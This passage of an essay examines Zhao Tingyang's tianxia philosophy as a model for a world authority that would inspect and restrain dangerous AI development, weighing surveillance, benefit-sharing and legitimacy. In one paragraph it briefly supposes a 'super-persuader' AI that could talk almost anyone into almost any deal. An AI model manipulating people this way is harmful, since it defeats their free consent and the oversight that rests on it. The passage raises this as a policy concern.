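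Zhao's revised Golden Rule makes enforcement harder still. The traditional version forbids doing to others what you would not like them to do to you. In *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy* (Hanafi, 2024), an interview with the sociologist Sari Hanafi, Zhao objects that this lets "I" decide what is good for everyone. His version forbids doing to others what they would not like. This works better between friends, but taken literally it lets anyone veto enforcement against themselves. A company secretly training a forbidden model would not like an inspection, and a state in an AI race would not like to lose its supply of chips.

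Zhao could avoid this problem with another proposal he made in Berlin. He suggested that everyone receives all human rights at birth as a kind of advance payment, and that a person who violates a right of others forfeits the same right. If this also applies to states, a state that endangers everybody loses its protection against being stopped. That would justify punishing a state that has broken the rules. It is less clear that it would justify inspecting states that have done nothing wrong, which an AI authority would have to do.

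### What Gauthier already offers

Walter Pfannkuche, a philosopher at the University of Kassel, asked in the same debate what relational rationality can do that individual rationality cannot. He cited the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a self-interested person does best by becoming a "constrained maximiser". Such a person keeps his agreements with people he expects to keep theirs, even when he could gain by cheating, because known cheats find no partners. Pfannkuche thought a society could organise itself on this basis by teaching it to everyone, and he saw no need to add anything.

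The race game shows how much Gauthier's argument depends on people's ability to read each other. Suppose a power thinks its rival is equally likely to be a constrained maximiser or a plain one that cheats whenever that is to its advantage. Being constrained is then the better policy only if two constrained powers are more than twice as likely to recognise each other as a constrained power is to be fooled by a cheat. Inspection makes recognition more likely and deception less likely, so it helps Gauthier's powers in the same way as Zhao's.

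Zhao answered Pfannkuche by using arithmetic to compare self-interested dealing with relational rationality. Self-interested dealing can end in three ways. Each side may get a fair share (1 + 1 = 2), which he thinks almost never happens because no rules are completely fair to everyone. Both may be ruined (1 − 1 = 0). Or the winner may take everything (2 + 0 = 2), though he allowed that 1.8 and 0.2 was more realistic. Relational rationality aims at 1 + 1 = 3, because people who fully trust each other hardly need to guard against each other, and they also open up opportunities for one another. He recalled Chinese villages where neighbours helped build each other's houses and bring in each other's harvests without payment or keeping count, and where friends gave a young couple money to set up home.

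This doesn't really meet the objection. Gauthier also thinks that cooperation creates more than the partners could make separately, which is why his maximisers want partners. Pfannkuche could even have used the village examples, since a farmer who will need help with next year's harvest has a selfish reason to help with this one. Zhao added that the custom has been dying out since capitalism took hold in China in the 1990s. If relational habits weakened that easily among neighbours, it would be optimistic to expect them to survive between Washington and Beijing, or between two AI companies in San Francisco.

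There is a better answer, though Zhao did not give it. If a government could build a superintelligence in complete secrecy, Gauthier's reason for keeping agreements would not apply, because it depends on others partly seeing what sort of partner one is. A relational government would still hold back, because secrecy would not reduce the harm to its rival. Relational rationality therefore does add something to constrained maximisation in cases where inspection fails. Unfortunately, outsiders could not tell whether a government had this virtue, so no rival could safely rely on it.

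### The whirlpool

Even if force is dangerous and virtue is unreliable, people might join an order because they want what it offers. In *The Whirlpool That Produced China*, Zhao argues that China grew mainly in this way, rather than by setting out to expand. In his account, the peoples around the central plains competed for the wealth and spiritual resources at the centre, and the competition pulled them in like a whirlpool. Once a people had joined, leaving was difficult or impossible. In Berlin, the American philosopher Roger Ames listed the main attractions as the Chinese script, the classical texts written in it, and a political theology that outsiders could adopt.

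The book calls this process a stag hunt, a phrase with two meanings. One is the game of trust described above. The other, as Hopwood-Phillips explains, comes from the ancient historian Sima Qian, who wrote that the Qin empire lost its stag in 207 BCE and that everyone else chased it. Here the stag is the throne, and the hunters are at war with each other.

Hopwood-Phillips thinks the historical record fits the second meaning much better. The Mongols and the Manchus founded their dynasties only after decades of war, and Tibet has resisted absorption since the seventh century. Smaller neighbours that stayed out of China's wars risked losing their land, so their participation is weak evidence of attraction. He cannot think of any aggressor in world history who cared more about gaining culture than about material gain. Zhao acknowledges that the contenders were not peaceful. His model may well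 explain why so many conquerors of China kept its script and institutions, but it does not show that attraction can replace force, because a more attractive centre gave people more reason to fight over it.

The whirlpool is an awkward precedent for AI because it describes a race rather well but is much less useful for stopping one. The prize at the centre is superintelligence, and companies and governments are already being drawn towards it by the prospect of wealth and power for whoever gets there first.

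The whirlpool also works slowly. Ames dates the beginning of China's to more than 3,000 years ago, and it lasted until the Qing dynasty fell in the twentieth century. The leading American AI companies, by contrast, are usually no more than a year ahead of their Chinese competitors. Zhao told Ames that Europe had missed two chances to form its own whirlpool, under Napoleon and under Germany before the First World War, and that the European Union's pull is too weak.

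Zhao (2024), in *Tianxia system for a future world and peace in the future*, says that tianxia belongs to the future and that today's world lacks the conditions for it. He repeats several of the material conditions he gave in Berlin, including AI, and adds a single world tax rate. On this timetable, the authority that should restrain dangerous AI would arrive only after people had developed AI much further. He suggests that global crises may force humanity to rethink how it organises itself, but a crisis with superintelligence might not leave anyone time to learn from it.

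A club would attract states more quickly, by offering members advanced chips, medical models and defensive software if they accepted inspections and limits on training. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 made a similar offer, promising help with peaceful nuclear energy to states that gave up the bomb. Nearly every country has joined it, but China and France did not do so until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew and then tested a bomb.

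Such a club would also involve some coercion. If a few companies make all the advanced chips, offering them to members means refusing them to everyone else, and a country that needs them to run its hospitals does not join freely. Zhao would want the benefits to reach every member, and many states would decide whether to join based on how the club shared them. But the state that expects to build superintelligence first has the least to gain from others' chips or models, and its membership matters most.

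## No outside: surveillance, refusal and exit in an all-inclusive order

A club can press a state to join by excluding it, but Zhao's principle of "no outside" (*wuwai*, 无外) would exclude nobody, so no person or country would be foreign or an external enemy. In 2009 Zhao based the principle on an old argument that, because heaven is impartial, tianxia is "of all and for all, and never of and for anybody in particular". He concludes that there are no chosen peoples and no pagans.

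### What the principle promises

Governments treat foreigners worse than their own people, and the law often lets them. Since 2008, Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has allowed American agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person, but not to target Americans in this way. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable in June 2026, it barred people because they were foreign, whatever they wanted the model for. In an order with no outside, a government would have to justify a restriction by what somebody might do with the model.

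Zhao's larger target is Carl Schmitt, the German jurist and Nazi Party member who defined politics by the distinction between friend and enemy. Zhao calls this a very honest picture of Western political thinking. According to Zhao and colleagues, Zhao said in Berlin that real politics turns enemies into friends and that a war proves politics has failed. In a tianxia system, as Zarrow summarises it, people would still differ, but nobody would aim to annihilate the other side. Shuchen Xiang compares the idea to the world without racial hierarchy that decolonial thinkers hope for.

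The principle also covers what economists call externalities, the costs that somebody's actions impose on others. Zhao said in Berlin that internalising the world would leave no negative externalities. If a laboratory in a country of 50 million people runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing everybody on Earth, the expected loss is 50,000 of the country's own people but about 8 million people worldwide. If the project would also save a million of the country's citizens from disease, and nobody else, a government that counts only its citizens will go ahead, while one that counts everybody will not.

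This is the best argument for the principle, and accepting it requires no interest in the Zhou dynasty. Luise Müller said in Berlin that many liberal philosophers would accept some version of "no outside". She thought the pressing question was on what terms the order would include everyone.

She was right to press the point, because governments also push risks onto their own citizens. Between 1951 and 1962 the United States carried out 100 nuclear tests above ground in Nevada. It preferred to test when the wind blew away from Las Vegas and Los Angeles, which often meant towards thinly populated parts of Utah. The people downwind were American citizens who could vote. Congress apologised and offered compensation in 1990.

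### A state that refuses inspection

If a state refused to let the world authority inspect its data centres, under Zhao's principle the authority could not treat it as an enemy. It might treat the state as a criminal, since in his account the Zhou centre supervised social and political conditions in the subordinate states and punished those that broke the common law. Or it might treat the state as a relative, since he wants to rebuild the world on the model of the family, and families try to persuade a stubborn member.

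It is not clear whether a state that refuses to join is inside the system. Asian Review of Books' *"Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance" by Zhao Tingyang* describes a system in which "the benefits of joining … outweigh those of staying outside", but which has no externality. A state cannot weigh up staying outside if there is no outside. On a mild reading, "no externality" means only that membership is open to all. The refusing state is then a non-member whom the others hope to attract, and its data centres go uninspected. On a strong reading, everybody already belongs and the inspectors have a right to enter. An authority over dangerous AI needs the strong reading, because one uninspected laboratory might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

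But the strong reading can leave the refuser worse off than an enemy. The laws of war forbid a captor to punish captured soldiers merely for having fought, and most wars end with the two governments negotiating. A criminal gets neither benefit. Schmitt warned that people who fight in the name of humanity cast their opponents as enemies of humanity, and so fight with less restraint. Schmitt's own politics were inhumane, but Zhao needs to answer him here. Under the MIRI draft, a strike on an illegal data centre is one state using force against another, and the attacker has to publish its reasons, whereas in a world with no outside the same strike could be treated as police work.

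Traditional families have a head, which complicates the kinder-sounding idea of treating the refuser as a relative. Stefan Gosepath objected in Berlin that Confucian ethics assumes the father knows what is best for the family and the ruler knows what is best for the people. On this view, the ruler should take the people's wishes into account, but in the way a parent listens to small children. Gosepath doubted that those who obey could tell a good father from a bad one, and asked why they should obey if they could. Zhao agreed that this hierarchy is a serious problem and said he wants to remove it. Without it, though, it is unclear who settles the quarrel when persuasion fails.

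It would be better to treat the state as a party to a dispute, with a right to be heard by judges who do not work for the inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention has something a little like this. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another. The inspected state may not refuse, but it may shield sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, and the convention's executive council can stop an abusive request by a three-quarters vote. In the convention's first 25 years no member demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows how a powerful state would react to one. A tianxia system could copy the procedure, but the idea comes from arms control, not from "no outside".

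### Somewhere else to go

A dissident who wants to leave has a different problem. Zhao says that people under the Zhou could move to any state they liked. After leaving his native Lu, Confucius spent about fourteen years travelling between states, looking for a ruler who would take his advice.

Moving to another state helped a fugitive only if that state had different rules and would let him in. The historian Sima Qian tells how Shang Yang, the minister who had imposed strict controls on the state of Qin, had to flee in 338 BCE after his patron died. An innkeeper turned him away because Shang Yang's own law punished anyone who lodged a guest without papers, and the neighbouring state of Wei refused to shelter him.

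In Berlin, Walter Pfannkuche argued that every large society has minorities whose aims and beliefs the majority ignores, and that this would be even truer of a world state with no outside. He therefore proposed that people should be free to emigrate, or to move around within a world state, and that regions should have their own laws where their people disagree. In the published reply, Zhao answers Pfannkuche's other points but not this one. His list of subjects for the upper layer also omits migration, so states would apparently still decide whom to admit. If so, the modern system would lack the freedom to migrate that he admires in the ancient one.

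Pfannkuche's proposal would greatly benefit most people. Few can now move to the country of their choice, so a world with free movement would give people far more options than it took away. But moving lets people escape a law only if the regions' laws differ. A world rule on AI would have to be the same everywhere, so a scientist who objected to it could not avoid it by moving from Lyon to Lagos.

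People with nowhere to go will not necessarily improve the place they are in. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that easy exit can weaken protest, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. This does happen, but in East Germany in 1989 leaving and protesting helped each other. As tens of thousands escaped through Hungary, the crowds at home grew, and some protesters chanted that they were staying. Protest is also more dangerous when the protester has no refuge if it fails.

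### What would forbid universal monitoring?

The principle of "no outside" does not forbid the authority to watch everyone all the time, with something like Bostrom's freedom tag, because it settles who belongs to the order but not what the order may do to them. It even removes one common complaint about surveillance, that a government is spying on foreigners, since no one would be a foreigner. Agencies would be equally inclusive whether they gave everyone the protection that citizens now have or watched everyone as they now watch foreigners.

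The economic side of the principle makes this worse. An authority that must remove every externality has to concern itself with anything a person does that might harm others. If a dangerous technology becomes easy to use, that includes what people do at home. The family model does not limit this surveillance, since parents watch their children for the children's own good.

Zhao's idea of impartiality might set one limit on surveillance. If the order is for everybody and for nobody in particular, officials, experts and heads of government are inside it too, and the system must watch them as closely as anyone else. Zhao does not draw this conclusion, but it is a natural one. It would rule out a scheme in which only ordinary people wore the tag, but would still permit one in which everyone did.

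Zhao's idea of harmony also would not protect critics very reliably. Tang (2025), in *Rethinking Tianxia and Global Governance in 2025*, repeats the common warning that harmony can silence dissent. Zhao has a good reply in a story from about 530 BCE. A duke praised people who shared his opinions, and his minister Yanzi told him that this was sameness, not harmony. Yanzi compared harmony to a well-made soup and said nobody could bear to eat one made only of water. But he was defending a minister's right to disagree with his lord, and his comparison still leaves the ruler to choose which views to include, as a cook chooses ingredients.

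In Berlin, Zhao did warn of a new despotism. Just before that, he said that the internet, contrary to early predictions, had spread prejudice, rumour and hatred and had left people's privacy and freedom open to violation at any moment. He concluded that the further technology advances, the more the world needs a tianxia system. He therefore uses the warning to justify creating the authority but not to limit its powers. Yet the tianxia system would depend on the same technologies and could itself be the despotism he fears.

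### Rights on credit

openDemocracy's *New approach to human rights and China* remarked that human rights were conspicuously absent from Chinese intellectuals' discussions of tianxia, except as a Western imposition that a Chinese order would cure. Zhao is an exception. The University of California Press lists "human rights as credit rights" among Zhao's known theories, and it contains the best limit on surveillance that his work has to offer.

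He dislikes the usual view that people have human rights by nature and cannot lose them, because he thinks it neglects victims. If a murderer gets seven years in prison, he says, the court has treated seven years as equal to a whole life. He nevertheless supports abolishing the death penalty. He would replace natural rights with the advance payment of rights he proposed in Berlin. Everyone would receive these rights at birth but could forfeit them, one by one, by violating the rights of others.

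Zhao treats duties as the foundation because he holds that a duty always implies a right, while a right does not imply a duty for its holder in the same way. My duty not to rob you, for example, gives you a right not to be robbed by me.

The theory limits monitoring more strictly than it appears to. A newborn child has full credit, and so does an adult who has never violated anyone's privacy, so an authority that watched them would be taking away a right they had not forfeited. On this view, universal surveillance is wrong in principle, and a court could consistently allow a search only if it had evidence against a particular person. Zhao said in Berlin that a tianxia system must respect everyone's rights in this sense, which is a firmer commitment than anything in "no outside".

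The weakness is that people can forfeit their rights. Taken literally, this means a torturer would lose his right not to be tortured, whereas most legal systems protect even the worst prisoners from torture. Since rights would depend on conduct, the authority would have a standing reason to collect records on everyone, to know who had forfeited theirs. It would also gain by defining violations broadly. If running an unregistered model "violates" the safety of others, a hobbyist may forfeit many of his rights.

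*Two Philosophical Controversies about the Concept of Human Rights* (Gan, 2009) sets out the case against making rights depend on duties, though it does not discuss Zhao. Gan argues that a human right is first of all a power to put other people under an obligation, so a person's human rights concern what others owe him, not what he has done. Everyone has these rights equally, whatever their abilities or efforts. Part of this argument does not count against Zhao, who also gives rights to people who have done nothing to earn them, but the rest applies to his view that rights can be forfeited. A government that wants to watch or silence somebody will usually say that he has behaved badly, and under a theory of forfeiture bad behavior can justify taking away his rights.

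Gan also gives a reason to want a world order. Rights that exist only in morality are weak, while rights that exist only in national law end at the border and often depend on the government that is violating them. He describes Jürgen Habermas's hope for a law of world citizens, under which a person could claim rights against any state, including his own. Gan thinks states must secure human rights first, and a world state's legal system must do so after them. A dissident could then appeal to that legal system instead of fleeing abroad.

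Europe has built part of such a system. Individuals in 46 countries can take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights, and in 2021 the court ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. The ruling still allowed bulk interception with proper safeguards. The Council of Europe expelled Russia after it invaded Ukraine, and people in Russia cannot take their government to the court over anything it has done since September 2022. An order that no state could be outside would have preserved their access to the court. For this purpose "no outside" protects people, provided that it binds states and still leaves people free to go.

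### The health code and the phone records

China's pandemic health codes show how governments have used protective surveillance on their own people. Cities gave residents a code on their phones. A green code let the holder travel and enter buildings, while a red one indicated a risk of infection and could lead to quarantine. In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze withdrawals. When depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, in June to demand their money, many found that their codes had turned red although they had no known exposure to the virus.

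The city's discipline inspection commission reported on June 22 that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had scanned a code in Zhengzhou. The other 871 had scanned a Zhengzhou code that somebody sent them, without coming to the city. The commission punished five officials, including the deputy secretary of the party committee that oversees the city's police and courts.

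Officials also found new uses for such data. According to Luo (2025), in *利维坦* ("Leviathan"), the organisers of the 2023 Asian Games in Hangzhou merged the health codes, purchases and movements of 3 million spectators into digital profiles. They could then spot dangerous crowding early and steer people elsewhere with coupons. This was a much more benign use of health codes than the one in Zhengzhou, but it still had nothing to do with disease.

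The American case began in October 2001, when President Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. From 2006 the agency relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that practically everyone's records were relevant, and a secret court accepted this.

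Analysts could search the records only for phone numbers with a suspected link to terrorism, and in 2012 they used fewer than 300. But they could follow the calls outwards from each number for three steps. If every person has 75 contacts and none overlap, three steps from one number reach 75 × 75 × 75, or about 420,000 numbers. The agency also broke its own rules. In 2009 it admitted to the court that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on its daily alert list had met the required standard of suspicion.

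The Zhengzhou officials used a health system to stop a protest, whereas the NSA kept looking for terrorists but stretched a power over suspects until it covered nearly everyone. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended bulk collection that November, fourteen years after it began.

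The people affected in both cases were insiders, and inclusion did not protect them. It did help afterwards, because the American Civil Liberties Union could sue as a customer of a phone company whose records the agency had taken. A foreigner abroad would have had a much harder time in an American court. A world order that gave everyone that standing would improve on what liberal states have offered.

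But the corrections also came from outside. The depositors' complaints spread across China, and officials who had no part in misusing the codes had reason to act. Americans learned the details of the phone programme from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who fled to Hong Kong and then received asylum in Russia. When the British government made *The Guardian* destroy its copies of his files in London, the newspaper kept reporting from New York. People disagree about whether Snowden did right, but under a single jurisdiction he would have had nowhere to flee, and the newspaper would have had no office beyond the government's reach.

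A world authority over AI would have to create substitutes for these outsiders, such as courts it cannot dismiss and a press it cannot close. The authority could also hold less information. Records of what people ask their AI models would reveal far more than lists of phone calls, so it would be safer to leave such records with individual states, or not to collect them.

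## Confucian improvement as a limit on those who control AI

Courts and a free press might stop a world authority from misusing what it knows about people, but not from keeping most of the wealth that AI produces. Zhao's answer to that problem is a rule he calls Confucian improvement, which he summarized in English for Hanafi as "one improves if-and-only-if all others improve". He takes it from Confucius's saying that a person who wants to stand should help others to stand, which he reads as a strict condition on anybody's success.

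### Three tests of a change

Economists have two well-known tests of whether a change makes a society better off, and Zhao thinks his own is better than either. Suppose a change affects several parties, and let *d* be each party's gain, negative for a loss.

- Pareto improvement, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto: nobody loses and somebody gains (every *d* is zero or more, and at least one is above zero).
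- The Kaldor–Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939: the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. If all the gains are in money, the *d*s must add up to more than zero.
- Confucian improvement: everybody gains (every *d* is above zero).

Here are three possible changes for three parties, A, B and C.

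| Gains of A, B and C | Total | Pareto | Kaldor–Hicks | Confucian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 0 | 11 | passes | passes | fails |
| 50, 50, −1 | 99 | fails | passes | fails |
| 100, 1, 1 | 102 | passes | passes | passes |

Zhao's test is the strictest, since any change that passes it also passes the other two. The two changes that fail it can easily be adjusted to pass. If A gives C 1 of its 10, the gains for A, B and C become 9, 1 and 1. If A gives C 2 of its 50, they become 48, 50 and 1. Kaldor and Hicks require only that the winners could compensate the losers, whereas Zhao's rule often requires the winners to transfer some of their gains.

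Zhao said in Berlin that a Confucian improvement means everybody gets a Pareto improvement at once. Economists already call this a strict Pareto improvement, so the test isn't new. Zhao's "if and only if" condition adds that people's gains must depend on each other. In 2009 Zhao described two players whose fortunes rise and fall together, so that each does best by helping the other. A single payment would not connect people in this way. A fund that paid its managers a bonus only in years when every member country's dividend had risen would come closer.

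Taken literally, the "if and only if" in Confucian improvement would allow an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would have improved without the others. To rule that out, Zhao needs relational rationality, which puts avoiding mutual harm first.

The rule can also be too strict. Suppose an AI model helped to cure a disease that exists in only one country. Some people would gain and the rest would not, so the cure would fail Zhao's test although it hurt nobody. The Peking University economist Yao Yang (2015), in *作为一种分配正义原则的帕累托改进* ("Pareto improvement as a principle of distributive justice"), defends the looser test of Pareto improvement. He argues that each grand theory of justice puts one value first, so applying it tends to start ideological fights, whereas Pareto improvements let a society advance some values without damaging others. Zhao could reply that an authority should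 judge whole packages of decisions, so that the next cure helps somebody else. That is sensible, but somebody would have to keep track of who had gained from each decision.

### What an AI authority would owe

A world authority that followed Confucian improvement would have to make sure that AI left every person as well as every country better off, because the definition that Zhao and colleagues record refers to any one person's interests. When US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June 2026, foreign customers lost a model they used. Under this rule, the US government would have owed them compensation unless the extra safety was worth more to them than the model.

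The authority would also have to compensate people for the burdens of control. Inspections take up a data centre's time and may expose its secrets. Under the MIRI draft, officials would interview and track researchers. These researchers would be safer along with everybody else, but if they lost more than they gained, the authority would have to compensate them enough to leave them slightly better off.

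Compensating people for being watched would be cheap if the authority watched few of them. Paying 70,000 specialists $10,000 a year each would cost $700 million. Paying all eight billion people $1,000 a year each for the privacy lost by wearing something like Bostrom's freedom tag would cost $8 trillion, or about 7 per cent of world output. These figures are invented, but Zhao's rule, unlike "no outside", would give an authority a reason to watch as few people as possible.

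Writers on AI risk already had their own sharing rule. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He thought a company could comply by adopting a windfall clause, which would let shareholders keep profits up to some very large sum, such as a trillion dollars a year, and divide the rest equally among all people.

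Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that fairness requires everyone to get part of the benefit if AI goes well, because everyone would bear part of the risk. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They draw from this a general principle that policymakers should consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them. Compensation in advance matters most where victims could not be compensated afterwards, for instance because they would be dead. Bostrom and his co-authors also caution that charging innovators for the risks they create without rewarding them for the benefits could discourage useful experiments.

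They also think generosity would be cheap. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of output would give everybody $40,000 a year. But the same growth would make it cheap to compensate people for surveillance. The $8 trillion a year would be little more than a tenth of 1 per cent of output, so the cost would hardly restrain an authority that already had the wealth from superintelligence.

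So Zhao adds little to the claim that everybody should share in the gains, but his rule would apply earlier and more widely. Under the windfall clause, a company could earn almost a trillion dollars a year before it had to share anything. Under Zhao's rule, its owners could not get ahead unless everybody else did too, though cheaper products might count as a gain for others. Bostrom and his co-authors argue that the girl is owed compensation because she is at risk, so an authority that made AI perfectly safe would owe her nothing on that ground. Under Zhao's rule, it would still owe her a gain. His rule would apply to each measure the authority took, such as an inspection, as well as to the final windfall.

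Repaying people for the burdens of regulation has also been proposed before. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post on how the United States could use AI's benefits in diplomacy, discusses Cullen O'Keefe's plan for a coalition of states that would regulate AI at home and share its benefits to make up for the burden. But the coalition would pay governments, which might not pass the money on to the researchers their officials watch.

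In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe how countries could share AI's benefits by sharing resources, access or profits. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) find that AI governance has no systematic mechanisms for sharing these benefits, and warn that billions of people may be left out.

### A veto for everybody

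Suppose a company expects to earn 20 from a training run that the authority considers too dangerous, and a ban would be worth 1,000 to everybody else. The ban fails Zhao's test because the company loses. The authority could pay the company 21 to stop, but this would reward people for starting dangerous projects. If the authority cannot act without the company's agreement, the company might demand 900 instead, and everybody else would still be better off paying.

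Bargaining like this also takes time. Bostrom and his co-authors think the world may need to impose rules on AI much faster than governments can negotiate and ratify a treaty.

Zhao does not defend a veto. He told Müller in Berlin that no existing constitution has had everybody's consent, that 100 per cent agreement is almost impossible, and that the closest thing to it would be a system in which reason decides. He also distinguishes what people need from what they want, giving the example of a teacher who tries to pass on good knowledge that students may not want to learn. On this view, a company's refusal doesn't prove that the ban has harmed it, and the authority's experts could decide that the company, too, needs a world without the dangerous model.

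If the parties judge their own gains, any of them can block a ban. Letting the authority judge for them removes that veto, but it also removes most of the protection, because the authority can then approve almost anything it wants to do. Even real consent might not be enough. Bostrom and his co-authors argue that people would need stronger protection than their own agreement if there were a "super-persuader", an AI able to talk almost anybody into almost any deal. An authority with such an AI could get sincere consent from nearly everyone in the world.

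Pfannkuche found a similar difficulty in Zhao's account of legitimacy. Zhao starts from rules that everybody agrees to, decides that such agreement is impossible, and turns to majorities. He does not trust majorities, so he then appeals to "the hearts of the people". Pfannkuche pointed out that this means rules so good for everybody that everybody would accept them, which is where Zhao started. Zhao admitted the circularity, but replied that philosophical theories can hardly avoid it and that it isn't always a mistake. That may be true in philosophy, but a circular account of legitimacy would not help a court decide whether a particular ban was lawful.

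A better solution is to apply the rule to the authority's constitution instead of to each decision. Everybody gains from letting firefighters break down doors to reach fires, including those who will one day lose a door. Suppose each of three countries gains 20 from knowing that the authority can stop the other two, and one of them will lose 30 from a ban. If each is equally likely to be the target, each has an expected loss of 10 and so an expected net gain of 10 from the arrangement.

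But if everybody knows the ban will hit A, A expects to lose 10 overall and will refuse. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that countries agree to share the gains while nobody is sure who will build advanced AI first, as a kind of insurance. By late 2026 a few American and Chinese companies were the obvious candidates, so their governments had much less reason to sign.

### Better off than what?

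Müller also asked Zhao what counts as an advantage and what baseline he would measure it from. Zhao answered with his argument from coexistence and did not name a baseline, although the result depends heavily on which baseline the authority uses. Suppose a treaty would leave the leading AI country with 60, its rival with 50, and a country without an AI industry with 40.

| What would happen without the treaty | Positions without it | Change the treaty makes | Confucian test |
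|---|---|---|---|
| Things stay as they are today | 50, 45, 35 | +10, +5, +5 | passes |
| The leader wins the race, as it expects | 100, 20, 20 | −40, +30, +20 | fails |
| The race ends in catastrophe | 0, 0, 0 | +60, +50, +40 | passes |

If the baseline is catastrophe, a world police state that left each country with 5 would also pass. An authority that could choose the baseline could justify almost anything by comparing it with extinction. If a leading company chose the baseline instead, it could reject any limit that reduced the fortune it expects to make.

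Even today's world is not a neutral starting point. Pfannkuche objected that Pareto improvements are possible under slavery too, and his example also counts against Zhao's stricter test. A slave owner who feeds his slaves better and gets more work out of them makes everyone better off. Freeing them fails the test unless somebody compensates the owner. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament granted £20 million to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

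A company or government that controlled superintelligence would be in the slave owner's position. It would lose by giving up control, so a rule that measured gains from the status quo would protect it and could help make its control permanent.

Zhao granted that his rule cannot guarantee a fully just society. He guessed that Pfannkuche was thinking of equality, complained that philosophers have attached conflicting demands to that idea, and insisted that his test is still better than Pareto's or the Kaldor–Hicks test. In replying this way, he missed the worst thing about slavery, which is that one person owns another, however well the owner feeds the slave. Zhao's theory of credit rights gives a better answer, because if everybody receives all human rights at birth, nobody can start out as a slave. But that answer relies on these rights rather than on the improvement rule to forbid slavery.

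### Richer and less powerful

The change in the first table that is most worrying for AI passes all three tests. Suppose three powers, A, B and C, start with 100 each and gain 100, 1 and 1 every year. After one year A has 200, and B and C have 202 between them. After two years A has 300 and they have 204. A balance like that of the Zhou, in which two large states could match the king, is lost within two years, even though every power gains each year.

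Gosepath raised this problem in Berlin. He said that Zhao's rule neither makes the gains equal nor brings people up to an equal level. A shrewd ruler with a persuasive ideology could keep the others obedient by letting them have small benefits. Zhao agreed about the danger of domination, but replied that he had never promised equal well-being. He fears that equality in everything might lead to a "heat death" of civilization, like that of a universe that has run down until nothing more can happen. This answers a demand for equal incomes, but people can accept large differences in wealth and still object to one party ruling the rest.

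Zhao could apply his rule to power as well as to goods, but power is largely relative. If A's share of the total rises from a third to a half, the others' combined share must fall, so a shift in the balance can never benefit everyone. The rule would forbid A's rise, but it would also forbid reducing a tyrant's power.

Besides universal benefit, Bostrom and his co-authors want, as a separate aim, to avoid any unnecessary concentration of wealth and influence. They argue that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own lives than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. The AI-risk literature thus offers a safeguard that Zhao's rule lacks, but it is conditional, because Bostrom and his co-authors also think some actor may need the option of creating a singleton or a regime of intensive surveillance if nothing less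 would prevent a catastrophe.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* separates benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which changes it. It suggests that the United States could offer benefits such as access to models one to three generations behind the best, through a connection that Washington could cut at any time. A country that got better medicine this way would have gained by Zhao's test, but it would also depend on Washington. The longer GovAI report that Clare and her colleagues summarise lists technological self-determination among the reasons people give for sharing, and this kind of access does little to advance that goal. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* predicts that sharing will most likely continue to reinforce the concentration of global power.

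The lack of power also makes the benefits less secure. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that advanced AI might let the leading state break nearly all its promises with few consequences. It suggests that states build trust through small, reversible steps or put valuable assets in escrow, which they would lose if they broke the agreement. These methods work only while the leader still has something to fear from the others. Zhao's rule therefore governs how the people who control AI share its goods, and it limits their power only if others are already strong enough to enforce it. If A, B and C gain 100, 1 and 1, B and C are better off this year, but they may have no way to make A share its gains next year.

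## Who decides, and how a bad world authority could be removed

Whether the strongest party keeps sharing its gains depends on who runs the authority and whether anyone can replace them. Zhao thinks the right to rule belongs to whoever has "the people's hearts" (*minxin*, 民心), an old Chinese phrase for the popular support that makes a government legitimate.

### The people's hearts

Zhao (2006) argues in *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept ‘All-under-Heaven’ (Tian-xia)* that a ruler may claim Heaven has chosen him, but the proof is that people choose to follow him. Zhao thinks a careful observer learns more from what people do than from counting ballots, because money distorts elections, the media mislead voters and some people vote tactically.

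The classic example comes from Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE. When the legendary king Yao died, his minister Shun withdrew so that Yao's son could take the throne. But the lords paid their respects to Shun instead, people brought him their lawsuits, and singers sang about him. Mencius concluded that Heaven had chosen Shun, since Heaven does not speak but sees with the people's eyes.

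A ruler could fail this test. But in the same paper Zhao describes an "unspoken theory" behind it, that most people do not know what is best for them, but the elite do, and should decide for them. He relied more on this idea in Berlin. Zhao and colleagues record that Christian Neuhäuser asked how anyone could win the people's hearts across the whole world. Zhao answered that the concept had never been properly defined, and that he regretted comparing it to Rousseau's general will. He said it roughly means whatever meets everyone's needs and therefore gets everyone's agreement, and that people need much less than they want.

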